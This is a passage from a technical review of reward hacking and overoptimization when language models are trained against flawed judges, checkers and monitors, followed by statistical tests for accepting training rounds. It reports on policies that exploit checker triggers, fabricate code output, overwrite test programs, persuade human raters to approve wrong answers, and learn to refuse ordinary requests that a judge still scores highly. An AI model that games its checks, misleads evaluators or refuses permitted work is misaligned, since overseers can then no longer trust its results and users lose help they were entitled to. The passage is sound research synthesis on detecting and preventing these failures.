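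The error rates also have to hold for the policy's own answers. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated these rates on 747 correct and 747 wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, but they made the wrong ones by altering numbers in correct solutions. A reward model may catch such changes more easily than the mistakes a policy makes.

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction with half of the labels replaced by the model's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi note that the correction failed even with the true noise rates. On MATH-500, the corrected run did about as well as plain GRPO and more than 3 points worse than clean training. A single positive factor applied to all prompts can't reverse the sign on those where J is negative. Reversing it would require knowing which labels are wrong, and a developer who knew that could correct them instead.

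## Judge flaws that training can find

Randomly flipped labels contain no pattern for a policy to learn. A judge's errors are more dangerous when they occur on one recognizable kind of response, because training can make that kind of response more common. An error is an *exploitable flaw* if a policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it.

The earlier example with trick answers illustrates this, with slightly different scores and larger steps. The policy gives good answers 50% of the time (quality 1, judge's score 0.8), bad answers 49% of the time (quality 0, score 0.2) and trick answers 1% of the time (quality 0, score 1). We apply the exponential update repeatedly with η = 0.5. The last column shows how often the judge ranks a good answer above a bad or trick answer when both are drawn from the current policy.

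| Round | Judge's average | True quality | Share of tricks | Covariance of score and quality | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1% | +0.146 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 6% | +0.002 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 52% | −0.050 | 0% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 98% | −0.003 | 0% |

The judge's average score rises in every round, so the guarantee about the proxy objective holds, but true quality peaks at round 3. The covariance here equals the share of good answers times (0.8 minus the average score), so it turns negative when the average passes 0.8. A good answer then scores below average, and every further update makes good answers rarer. The judge ranked 98% of pairs correctly at the start because almost all worthless answers were plainly bad, and training removed those.

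We can also calculate when the tricks take over. Each update multiplies the odds of a trick against a good answer by exp(m/η), where m is the *reward margin*, the judge's score for a trick minus its score for a good answer. If good answers start with share g and tricks with share s, the two are equally common after

$$n = \frac{\eta}{m}\,\ln\frac{g}{s}$$

rounds, which is 9.8 here. Making the tricks 100 times rarer only delays this to round 21. Halving the margin doubles the time, and with a margin of zero or less the tricks never overtake good answers.

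The formula assumes that training can act on a response however small its probability, but a real run learns only from the responses it samples. In 500 steps of 256 responses each, a response with a probability of one in a million has about a 12% chance of appearing at least once. A very rare flaw may therefore stay harmless for a whole run, or surface in some runs but not others.

### Overoptimization of learned reward models

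Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label the data for smaller proxy models, so they could score every policy with both. *Overoptimization* is training past the point where the target objective starts to fall while the proxy objective still rises. Larger proxy models and more training data reduced it in their experiments but did not eliminate it. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), optimizing a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's own score, but the true reward improves only at first and then often falls.

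For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with the curve d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). A developer needs gold scores to fit α and β, so the formula can't be used to locate the peak in a run without them.

Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO and related methods, which train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, also overoptimize. The curves were similar, and quality often began to fall before training had finished one pass through the data.

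### Refitting the judge in every round

These experiments kept the preference data fixed. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested what happens when developers collect new labels and refit the judge. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

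In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at large divergences. But gains became small after three rounds, and every version tested still showed some overoptimization. The best setup trained each new proxy on the labels from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from the original model each time.

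Continuing from the previous round's policy worked worst. Policies trained this way overoptimized again in round 2, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds 3 and 4. But the improvement guarantees in earlier sections rely on this approach, because their proofs all compare the previous round's policy with an updated version of it. If training restarts each round instead, a theorem about one update no longer describes the difference between successive rounds' policies.

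With an exact update, the policy would have recovered easily. If a developer repairs the judge in the worked example after round 20, so that tricks score 0, the share of good answers rises from 2% to 91% in four rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure in their runs to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses become less varied and training finds few better ones to reinforce. They also tried starting each round from a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights. With this change, runs improved steadily on average, but the worst seeds still did not recover.

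The models are tiny by current standards, and the gold model is itself a reward model. Larger proxies consistently gave better results. The gain was largest when the policy was trained on the combined scores of the proxies from all rounds, but the blended starts also improved, so the ranking of the methods might change at a larger scale.

### Arithmetic with a flawed checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built flaws into a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer, so they could record true accuracy as well as the checker's reward. They trained two models for 500 steps on problems that never repeated. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 20.6% of problems on the first attempt and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%.

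| What the checker wrongly accepts | Qwen accuracy after training | OLMo accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and then do the sum, mostly correctly. Nearly every response soon received full reward, so the checker provided no further training signal and accuracy stopped rising. With "python", the models wrote code they could not run, then made up its output.

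The Youden index, J, doesn't predict this collapse. The checker accepts every correct answer, so J equals 1 minus the false-positive rate and can't be negative. It also means that a correct answer always gets the highest possible score, so an exact update could never lower the share of correct answers to any prompt.

The difference probably comes from the shared network. Fake code earns the reward on every problem, while a correct sum solves only one, so reinforcing fake code on one prompt makes it more likely on all of them. An exact update with a separate table of probabilities for each prompt doesn't have this side effect. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a small neural policy. Depending on the starting point, correctness fell from the beginning while acceptance rose, fell only later, or rose with acceptance throughout the recorded period.

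*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tests the role of shared errors more directly. The checker accepts one wrong answer for each of 64 prompts, and the experimenters vary how many prompts share the same wrong answer. The false-positive rate on a fixed set of responses stays constant. Sharing suppressed exploitation in some cases and amplified it in others. The error rate alone therefore doesn't determine the result, and a flaw that works on more prompts isn't always worse.

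#### Which phrases led to collapse

To find out why some triggers are worse than others, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases, one per run. They measured how often each phrase appeared before training, and its *conditional advantage*, which is the average true advantage of the responses that contain it. A negative value means that those responses are correct less often than usual. Four of the runs show the pattern:

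| Phrase the checker accepts | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but one did almost no harm and the other, which was about twice as common at the start, destroyed the model. Phrases with a positive value led to a plateau even when they were rare, because training made them more common along with correct answers. Each phrase had only one run, so the exact boundary between these outcomes is uncertain.

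A lower error rate at the start can lead to a worse result. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made strictly fewer errors than when it accepted them on both sides, yet the trained models were less accurate. One-sided acceptance probably teaches a model to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

#### When the flaw works only some of the time

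Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" flaw unreliable, so the checker only sometimes accepted responses that triggered it. At a 50% acceptance rate, the policy did not exploit the flaw, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker. At 80%, Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about step 100.

Reward margins can explain both results. A wrong answer with the trigger scores 0.5 or 0.8 on average, while a correct answer always scores 1. Under an exact update, wrong answers with the trigger become more common only while their average score is above the policy's. Once the policy solves enough problems to raise its average above theirs, they start to become less common.

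Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the half-strength result to a low conditional advantage. That can't be the reason, because the measure depends only on true correctness, not on how often the checker makes the mistake.

A flaw also has no effect if the policy never triggers it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced the word "python" during training, so its accuracy rose much as it did with a perfect checker. A developer who tested only that model would conclude that the checker was safe, although the same checker ruined two other models.

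Policies can learn to avoid a judge's errors as well as trigger them. When a checker rejected all answers in English, J started close to zero, so Qwen would not have been expected to learn if the errors were random. Instead, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues found that false negatives of this kind mostly delay training, because the policy can learn to give correct answers in a form the checker accepts.

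### Runs that collapsed onto wrongly accepted outputs

Nobody has to plant a flaw for this to happen. Gupta and Joshi collect several training runs in which policies found weaknesses that judges already had:

| Judge or checker | What happened |
|---|---|
| A language-model judge | 94% of the policy's outputs became the same content-free phrase |
| A judge that answers only yes or no | 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly onto empty responses |
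| A model that scores reasoning steps, used to reward final answers | Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31% |
| A fine-tuned judge that writes out its verdict | Its reward and true accuracy separated near step 450 |

In the runs that ended in empty responses, the policy settled on them within about 170 steps. Half of the seeds did not end this way, so a developer who ran the experiment only once could easily have seen no problem.

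Security tests before training did not always predict whether a policy would exploit the judge. One model that scores reasoning steps resisted gradient-based attacks, but a policy trained against it still exploited it. When researchers rephrased that policy's responses, 43% of the reward gain disappeared, which means much of the gain had come from wording.

*Gaia2* (2026) describes a comparable failure in an agent that uses tools. During reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex text, which the judge wrongly accepted. This happened only in search tasks where success normally takes a single action. Adding a general check on style stopped the behaviour in later experiments. This suggests that developers can fix a flaw they have noticed, but the judge may still have others.

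*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares flawed checkers with an exact one. The researchers turned written policies into executable rules, so they knew the correct reward for both the process and the outcome, then damaged one stage of the reward calculation at a time. Training with a checker that accepted too much produced a lower true reward than training with exact rewards in every replication, and the difference was significant in most. A second over-accepting checker with a different structure reduced the true reward even more.

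### What decides whether a policy finds a flaw

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a language-model judge and recorded when training began to exploit them. The judge graded responses against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. A second judge added 0.5 to the score whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, with four biases for each.

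The policy exploited six of the eight biases, all but the bias toward blessing phrases in the instruction tasks and the one toward a special format in the health tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare for the policy to discover in the time available, so a longer run might have found them.

| Bias | Tasks | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio early in training |
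|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Health | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Special format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often successful and unsuccessful responses contained the feature in the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means the feature was equally common in both. Self-praise was more common in failures, so training for real quality initially discouraged it. This is a correlation across only six runs and may not hold in general, but it agrees with Egashira's finding that a trigger spreads more easily when it accompanies correct work.

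Once the model had discovered a bias, how fast exploitation spread depended on how easily the model could produce the rewarded feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B used the required words in every trial and praised itself in 95%, but it produced the special format in only 66%. The format bias also spread much more slowly after exploitation began, taking about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

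In the worked example, a larger margin always makes the flaw spread faster. GRPO, however, divides rewards by their standard deviation, which may cancel much of a change in the size of the bonus. Reducing a known bias from 1.0 to 0.3 may therefore protect a GRPO run less than a developer expects.

Exploitation did not always leave a model worse than before training. On the health benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 at the start and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. The two policies that exploited words and blessing phrases scored 44.4 and 43.2, while the one that learned self-praise fell to 36.1. A test that compares only the final model with the starting model would pass the first two, even though they lost most of the improvement seen without a planted bias.

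#### Habits that a model brings to training

Earlier training can make a flaw easier for a policy to find. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy could overwrite the program that tested its answers. Six models first learned from example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models discovered the method, and their true reward stopped rising.

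Some researchers conclude from results like these that most exploitation comes from the starting model, and others that training amplifies it. The worked example is consistent with both views, because the tricks are present at 1% from the beginning and would stay at 1% without training. A small amount of bad behaviour in the starting model can therefore matter to a developer even if it has little effect on average quality.

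#### Judges that become less accurate as the policy improves

In the worked example, the judge's ranking accuracy fell because the mix of answers changed. In practice, better models may also write mistakes that are harder to recognize. The previous section's rise in wrongly accepted answers, from 32% to 83%, came from comparing models of different strength. Gupta and Joshi cite separate evidence from training itself, in which a model that scored reasoning steps became less accurate as the policy changed. They caution that this drift is still mostly a hypothesis for checkers with a reference answer.

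### Models that judge themselves

A model can also supply its own reward, for instance by grading its answers or preferring those it considers most likely. Such training adds no new information, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that it can still improve the model by making its existing knowledge easier to use. A model may recognize a good answer more reliably than it produces one, and training can close that gap. They call this *sharpening*.

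In the simplest version, the reward is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the starting model. The exponential update, with a penalty weight β in place of η, then gives

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(\ln \pi_{\text{base}}(y)/\beta\big) \;=\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

With β = 0.5, the update cubes each probability and then renormalizes. In the Australian chatbot example, this raises "Canberra" from 60% to 89%. If the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney" were swapped, the same update would lower "Canberra" from 30% to 11%. Sharpening helps on prompts where the model's most likely answer is correct and hurts where it is wrong, but the reward the model assigns itself rises in both cases.

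Huang and colleagues found that this reward contains useful information. In tests on six tasks and seven models, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. They also trained some of the models on answers selected this way and saw improvements.

Majority voting works on a similar principle. The model answers a question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the majority answer was correct for 37% of questions at the start, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct, because wrong answers were scattered and rarely matched a wrong majority. This kind of training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 12.9 to 40.2.

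The same process can destroy the conditions that made it work, because as the policy concentrates on fewer answers, its wrong answers start to agree and the majority vote rewards them. In a longer run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, even as the average reward kept rising. On large training sets, every reward of this kind in that study led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

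Freezing the self-judge doesn't reliably prevent this. In one comparison, a policy exploited a frozen judge near step 100, while a judge that changed along with the policy held up for all 150 steps. In other studies, longer runs collapsed even with a changing judge. Average accuracy can also hide losses. Across three models trained by majority vote, first-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%.

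### Policies that also fool the evaluator

Developers normally catch overoptimization by having an evaluator other than the training judge assess the model's outputs. This works only if the new evaluator doesn't share the judge's flaw.

Human judges can have such flaws too. In 2024, Wen and colleagues gave people limited time to check answers from models before and after training on human feedback. The training made the answers more convincing but not more often correct. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming tasks. A theorem that uses human choices as its oracle would still hold here, but the rising win rate it guarantees would partly measure persuasion.

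Model evaluators can fail in the same way. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to agree with it. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained policies against these smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

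| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, immediate score with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to very high levels |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to very high levels |

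A judge's agreement on a fixed set of responses poorly predicted how well policies trained with it would score with the gold judge. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table, yet policies trained with it scored far better with the gold judge than those trained with the rubric-assisted judge. Among judges that scored immediately, larger ones led to gold-judge scores that peaked higher and declined later, but policies exploited all of them, and a KL penalty did not prevent this.

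The high scores in the last two rows are misleading. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that the policy consistently refused ordinary requests, and that the gold judge rated these refusals highly. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this behaviour, but the judge still failed to detect it.

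The same policy also scored 89.6% on creative writing in Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts and GPT-4.1 as the judge. This was slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. A second policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. Policies that started from two Qwen models did not score as high.

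A developer running this training would have seen scores improve from the training judge, a stronger judge from another model family and an independent benchmark. All three scores came from language models, however, so their agreement did not establish that the policy did what users asked. Gold scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then jumped, so in a shorter experiment the reasoning judges might have appeared to resist exploitation.

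### The case that strong judges are enough

The best evidence for this comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compared two training judges with the majority vote of a panel of frontier models on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of judgments, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

With the stronger judge, the judge's reward stayed close to the panel's throughout training. Of the rubric criteria that a policy newly appeared to satisfy, the panel disagreed with 15% to 21% in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, with no upward trend in either. With the weaker judge, according to Gupta and Joshi, the medical figure rose from 39% to 65%. Exploitation therefore need not increase over a training run.

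Other results also show that a better judge gives a developer more rounds of useful training. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than its starting point, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In a second study, training with a 30-billion-parameter checker reached a best reward of 0.871, compared with 0.704 for a 4-billion-parameter one. The 14B judge that delayed exploitation in Liu's experiment is another example.

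It's harder to conclude that a strong judge removes the peak. The panel in the medical study consists of language models, which may share errors with GPT-OSS-120B. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones. Policies in Liu's experiment also thoroughly fooled GPT-OSS-120B, although it served there as the evaluator, not the training judge.

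A strong judge also can't fix a poor rubric. In the medical and science study, judges comparing whole responses without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had improved on the rubric's criteria but lost qualities that the rubric left out. In the worked example's terms, a grader that applies an incomplete rubric with perfect accuracy still gives high scores to low-quality responses.

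In the medical and science study, the stronger and weaker judges differ by 10 to 16 points of agreement. In Liu's table, all the judges are within about four points of each other, yet their policies had completely different outcomes. Agreement of 92% is therefore a reasonable minimum for these tasks, but reaching it does not make the target objective safe.

### Flawed rewards in production training

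AI companies have begun to describe such errors in their own products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains a harmless but persistent example. A reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports, from OpenAI's account, that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Its responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as ChatGPT's other responses.

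A feedback loop in training spread the habit to other personalities. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and creature mentions rose again in that model even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Once a policy has learned from a flawed reward, repairing the judge doesn't remove the policy's outputs from later training data.

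Goblins are easy to count, and users noticed them, but more serious exploitation can be harder to see. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that documents published with recent frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI report reward hacking, and that such behaviour has contributed to real-world incidents.

If developers add a monitor that penalizes cheating, it becomes part of the judge, so training can find the monitor's flaws too. Hu and colleagues warn that a monitor that works early in training may later miss the cheating that remains. Their alternative confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which developers delete after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some cheating that the monitor had missed, but they have tested it only with small models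 and simple monitors.

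## Testing each round and deciding when to stop

The bounds in the earlier sections are too loose to certify a realistic training round, and most don't account for a judge's errors. A developer can still test whether a particular round helped. The test needs an evaluator closer to the target objective than the training judge, and enough comparisons to distinguish a real gain from chance.

### The procedure for one round

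1. Write down the target measure before training starts. This means the prompts, who will compare the responses, the smallest gain worth having, and some control tasks with the largest acceptable loss on each. In the shorter Direct Nash Optimization run, AlpacaEval scores rose while accuracy on school mathematics fell, so a developer who picked the measure afterwards could have reported either result.

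2. Keep an evaluator that training never uses, either as a reward or for choosing settings and checkpoints. People with enough time to check the answers are a good choice but an expensive one. A second language model is cheaper and more likely to share the judge's flaws.

3. After training, label fresh outputs from the current policy, with two responses to each of a random set of prompts. Also label the responses that the judge scored highest, and keep them out of the averages. In the example with trick answers, the tricks were only 1% of responses at the start, but they made up the entire top 1% by judge's score.

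4. Estimate the judge's agreement with the labels *within* prompts, by correlating the difference between its two scores with the difference between the two labels. If the true correlation is 0.27, the figure that Landesberg measured for one judge, about 85 prompts give an 80% chance of showing that it is positive. If it is 0.05, that takes about 2,500. Landesberg also recommends reporting how often the judge gives tied scores. Repeat the estimate for each group of prompts, because a good average can hide a group where the judge is worse than chance.

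5. Have the evaluator compare the new model with the old one on fresh prompts, in random order and without knowing which is which. Run the control tasks, and compare the new model with a fixed set of earlier ones.

6. Choose one of four actions.

| Action | When it fits | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the new model | It wins by the planned margin and passes the control tasks | The comparisons in step 5 | A later model loses to an earlier one |
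| Shrink the step | The judge agrees with the labels, but the new model doesn't win | Half the step gives about half the gain, which takes four times as many comparisons to detect | Smaller steps don't win either |
| Repair the judge | Agreement is near zero or negative | New labels, and scores on a new scale | A fresh search finds more responses that the judge overrates |
| Roll back | The new model loses to an earlier one | All training since that model, and any data the discarded models wrote | The decline returns when training resumes |

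By the covariance rule, shrinking the step helps only if the judge's scores rise with true quality within prompts. Otherwise the judge needs repair.

When the comparison is inconclusive, the developer should keep the old model, but an inconclusive result is not evidence that the new model is worse.

### How many comparisons a round needs

If the new model's true win rate is 50% plus d, the number of independent comparisons without ties is about

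$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{4d^2},$$

where $z_\alpha$ = 1.645 for a 5% chance of accepting a model that is no better, and $z_\beta$ = 0.842 for an 80% chance of accepting one that is. A win rate of 51% then takes about 15,500 comparisons.

Ten rounds need a more reliable test in each round than a single round does. If each test has a 5% chance of accepting a model that is no better, and none of the ten new models is better, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is 40%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires an error rate of 0.5% per round. The test can also reject real improvements. If each of ten real improvements has an 80% chance of passing, all ten will pass only 11% of the time.

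| True win rate | One round | Each of ten rounds, 5% total error | The same, with an 80% chance that all ten improvements pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 15,500 | 29,200 | 52,600 |
| 52% | 3,900 | 7,300 | 13,200 |
| 55% | 620 | 1,170 | 2,100 |

Ten rounds that each gain one point would therefore take more than half a million comparisons in total. These figures are also optimistic for three reasons:

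- Ties carry no information about which model is better. If two thirds of comparisons are ties, 15,500 decisive ones take about 47,000 attempts.
- Comparisons on the same prompt are not independent. Twenty comparisons on each of 775 prompts also make 15,500, but if results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, they are worth only about 5,300 independent ones.
- Evaluators make mistakes. If they pick the wrong response 20% of the time at random, a 51% win rate looks like 50.6% and takes about 43,000 comparisons to detect.

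Winning every one of these tests doesn't rule out a cycle. In the earlier circular example, each policy beat its predecessor for 15 rounds, but the win rate over the starting policy rose to 55% by round 6, fell below 50% in round 12 and reached 45% in round 15. A developer who kept the starting model could detect the round 15 loss to it with about 620 comparisons. Detecting the loss in round 12, when the win rate is 48.7%, would take about 9,100.

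The fixed set should include the starting model and some later models, such as every fifth one accepted. Once newer models beat the starting model almost every time, their win rates against it are too similar to show which is better.

### What high-confidence policy improvement guarantees

Thomas and colleagues turned this kind of test into an algorithm with a stated error rate. The user picks a minimum performance and a probability δ. The algorithm then promises that the chance of returning a policy below that minimum is at most δ. It works from recorded runs of an old policy:

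1. Use one fifth of the runs to choose a single candidate policy.
2. For each remaining run, multiply the total reward by the candidate's probability of taking the recorded actions, divided by the old policy's. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's value, if the old policy sometimes takes every action the candidate would.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit for this average.
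4. If the limit is at or above the minimum, return the candidate. Otherwise report "No Solution Found".

Of the three ways compared for calculating the limit, the one that makes no false assumptions needed 900 runs to improve a policy on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to get up a hill. A resampling method needed as few as 50, but its error rate can exceed δ. In the experiments, the rate of wrong approvals stayed below 0.6%, while the allowed rate was 5%.

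The probability statement limits how often the algorithm returns a bad policy, but the share of returned policies that are bad can be higher than that limit. If 90 of 100 candidates are bad, a test with a 5% error rate approves 4.5 of them on average. If each of the ten good candidates has an 80% chance of passing, eight pass on average, so about 36% of the approved policies are bad.

In the experiments, the minimum was an estimate of the *initial* policy's performance. If that minimum is 0.6, performance could fall from 0.9 to 0.7 between rounds without violating the guarantee. To guarantee monotone improvement, a developer has to raise the minimum after every accepted round, which Thomas and colleagues mention as an option.

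The guarantee covers one round at a time. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's upper bound on the chance of an error over k rounds from 2δ to kδ. At δ = 5%, the bound for ten rounds is therefore 50%, not 10%. The guarantee also assumes that future situations resemble the recorded ones and that the recorded reward is the one that matters.

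Reweighting old runs makes sense when trying a new policy is dangerous or expensive, as in medicine, but it works badly for long language model responses. With a chi-squared divergence of 0.001 at each of 4,096 tokens, about 60 old responses carry as much information as one fresh response. A developer can usually sample the new model safely before release, so it is better to compare the models directly.

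### Spreading one error budget over many rounds

A developer often doesn't know in advance how many rounds training will take. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives round k an error rate of δ/(k(k+1)). These rates add up to at most δ, however long training lasts. With δ = 5%, the first round gets 2.5% and the tenth gets 0.045%.

The later tests then become very hard to pass. Wu and colleagues calculate that a model with a true win rate of 55% and a limit of 512 comparisons would pass their test 28.7% of the time at a 5% error rate, but only 4.6% of the time at the tenth round's error rate. At the tenth round's rate, no valid test could pass the model more than 14.6% of the time. These pass rates are low partly because their test allows early stopping. If the data were tested only once, the model would pass about 73% of the time at the 5% rate.

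*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compares acceptance rules on agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and workflow while the model's weights stay fixed. Each run had 30 rounds and 200 validation examples. The researchers measured the results on 300 other examples. The table averages six combinations of model and task.

| Rule for accepting an update | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Final gain (points) | Largest fall during a run (points) |
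|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher validation score | 45.6% | 23.6 | 4.96 |
| Error limit in each round (PACE) | 1.1% | 22.4 | 0.01 |
| Limit on any error in the whole run (SGM, looser version) | 0% | 2.8 | 0 |
| Limit on the share of accepted updates that are harmful (TRUST) | 2.8% | 24.8 | 0.05 |

Almost half of the updates that passed the loosest rule were not real improvements, yet that rule ended only about one point behind the best. Random acceptance errors did not ruin the result here, probably because the real gains were large. The stricter whole-run rule, which the table omits, accepted no updates.

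TRUST, the researchers' own method, guarantees much less than its results suggest. Its theorem covers only losses at least as large as a chosen tolerance, 10 points in these experiments, so ten accepted updates could each lose 9 points without counting as errors. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on medical software that describes this problem, in which a series of "not much worse" approvals adds up to a serious decline. Comparing each model with a fixed early one would reveal the decline.

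According to *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), changing a self-evolving system can alter the tasks it later faces. The paper's method widens its margin of error to allow for that shift, and keeps the old version when the result is uncertain.

Candidates competing in the same round can share one set of scores for the current model, which reduces the number of scores needed. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this, reuses scores from earlier rounds, and stops as soon as the answer is clear. Each round ends in "accept", "none better" or "undecided", and a candidate can qualify only if it also passes the control tasks. When a model rewrote its own system prompt, the method settled every round after reading 19.4% of the possible scores on average, with no wrong verdicts.

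### How a test set wears out

Fresh prompts and labels are expensive, so developers are tempted to use the same test set every round. Doing so gradually makes the scores less reliable. If 20 models all have a true win rate of 50%, the best of them will score about 53% on a set of 1,000 comparisons by luck alone. If developers then build the next round on that model, later scores on the same set will be inflated too.

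*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how repeated submissions can inflate a score in a machine learning competition with yes-or-no answers. A participant submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each question. The vote scores well above chance on the leaderboard but is right only half the time on new questions. After k submissions to a test set of n questions, the false gain is on the order of √(k/n).

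Their remedy, the Ladder, releases less information. It compares each submission with the best score so far and reports a new score only if the improvement exceeds a set margin; otherwise it repeats the old best score. Scores can improve by that margin only a limited number of times, so there are few possible sequences of reports for a participant to learn from. The error grows only with the cube root of log(k)/n.

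Working out the constants in the theorem shows when this helps. The goal is to keep the best score within 0.10 of its true value with 95% confidence.

| Submissions | One test set with the Ladder | A fresh test set each time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 26,000 questions | about 3,000 in total |
| 1,000 | about 43,000 questions | about 530,000 in total |

Fresh test sets are the better choice for ten training rounds. The Ladder is more useful for the hundreds of small decisions within a project, such as which settings to try.

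Blum and Hardt also describe a version that requires an improvement of one standard error, so the user doesn't have to choose a margin. It gave only a small false gain under their attack on 4,000 labels. On real submissions from a Kaggle competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, although there was little overfitting in that competition. They call the rule a heuristic, since a submission that is no better passes about 15% of the time. This makes it too weak to be the acceptance test for a training round.

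The protection also depends on developers not reading the individual test responses, which reveal far more than the announced score. Adding users weakens it too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten teams that each run their own Ladder on one test set may need ten times as much data as one team.

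### Evidence on repairing the judge

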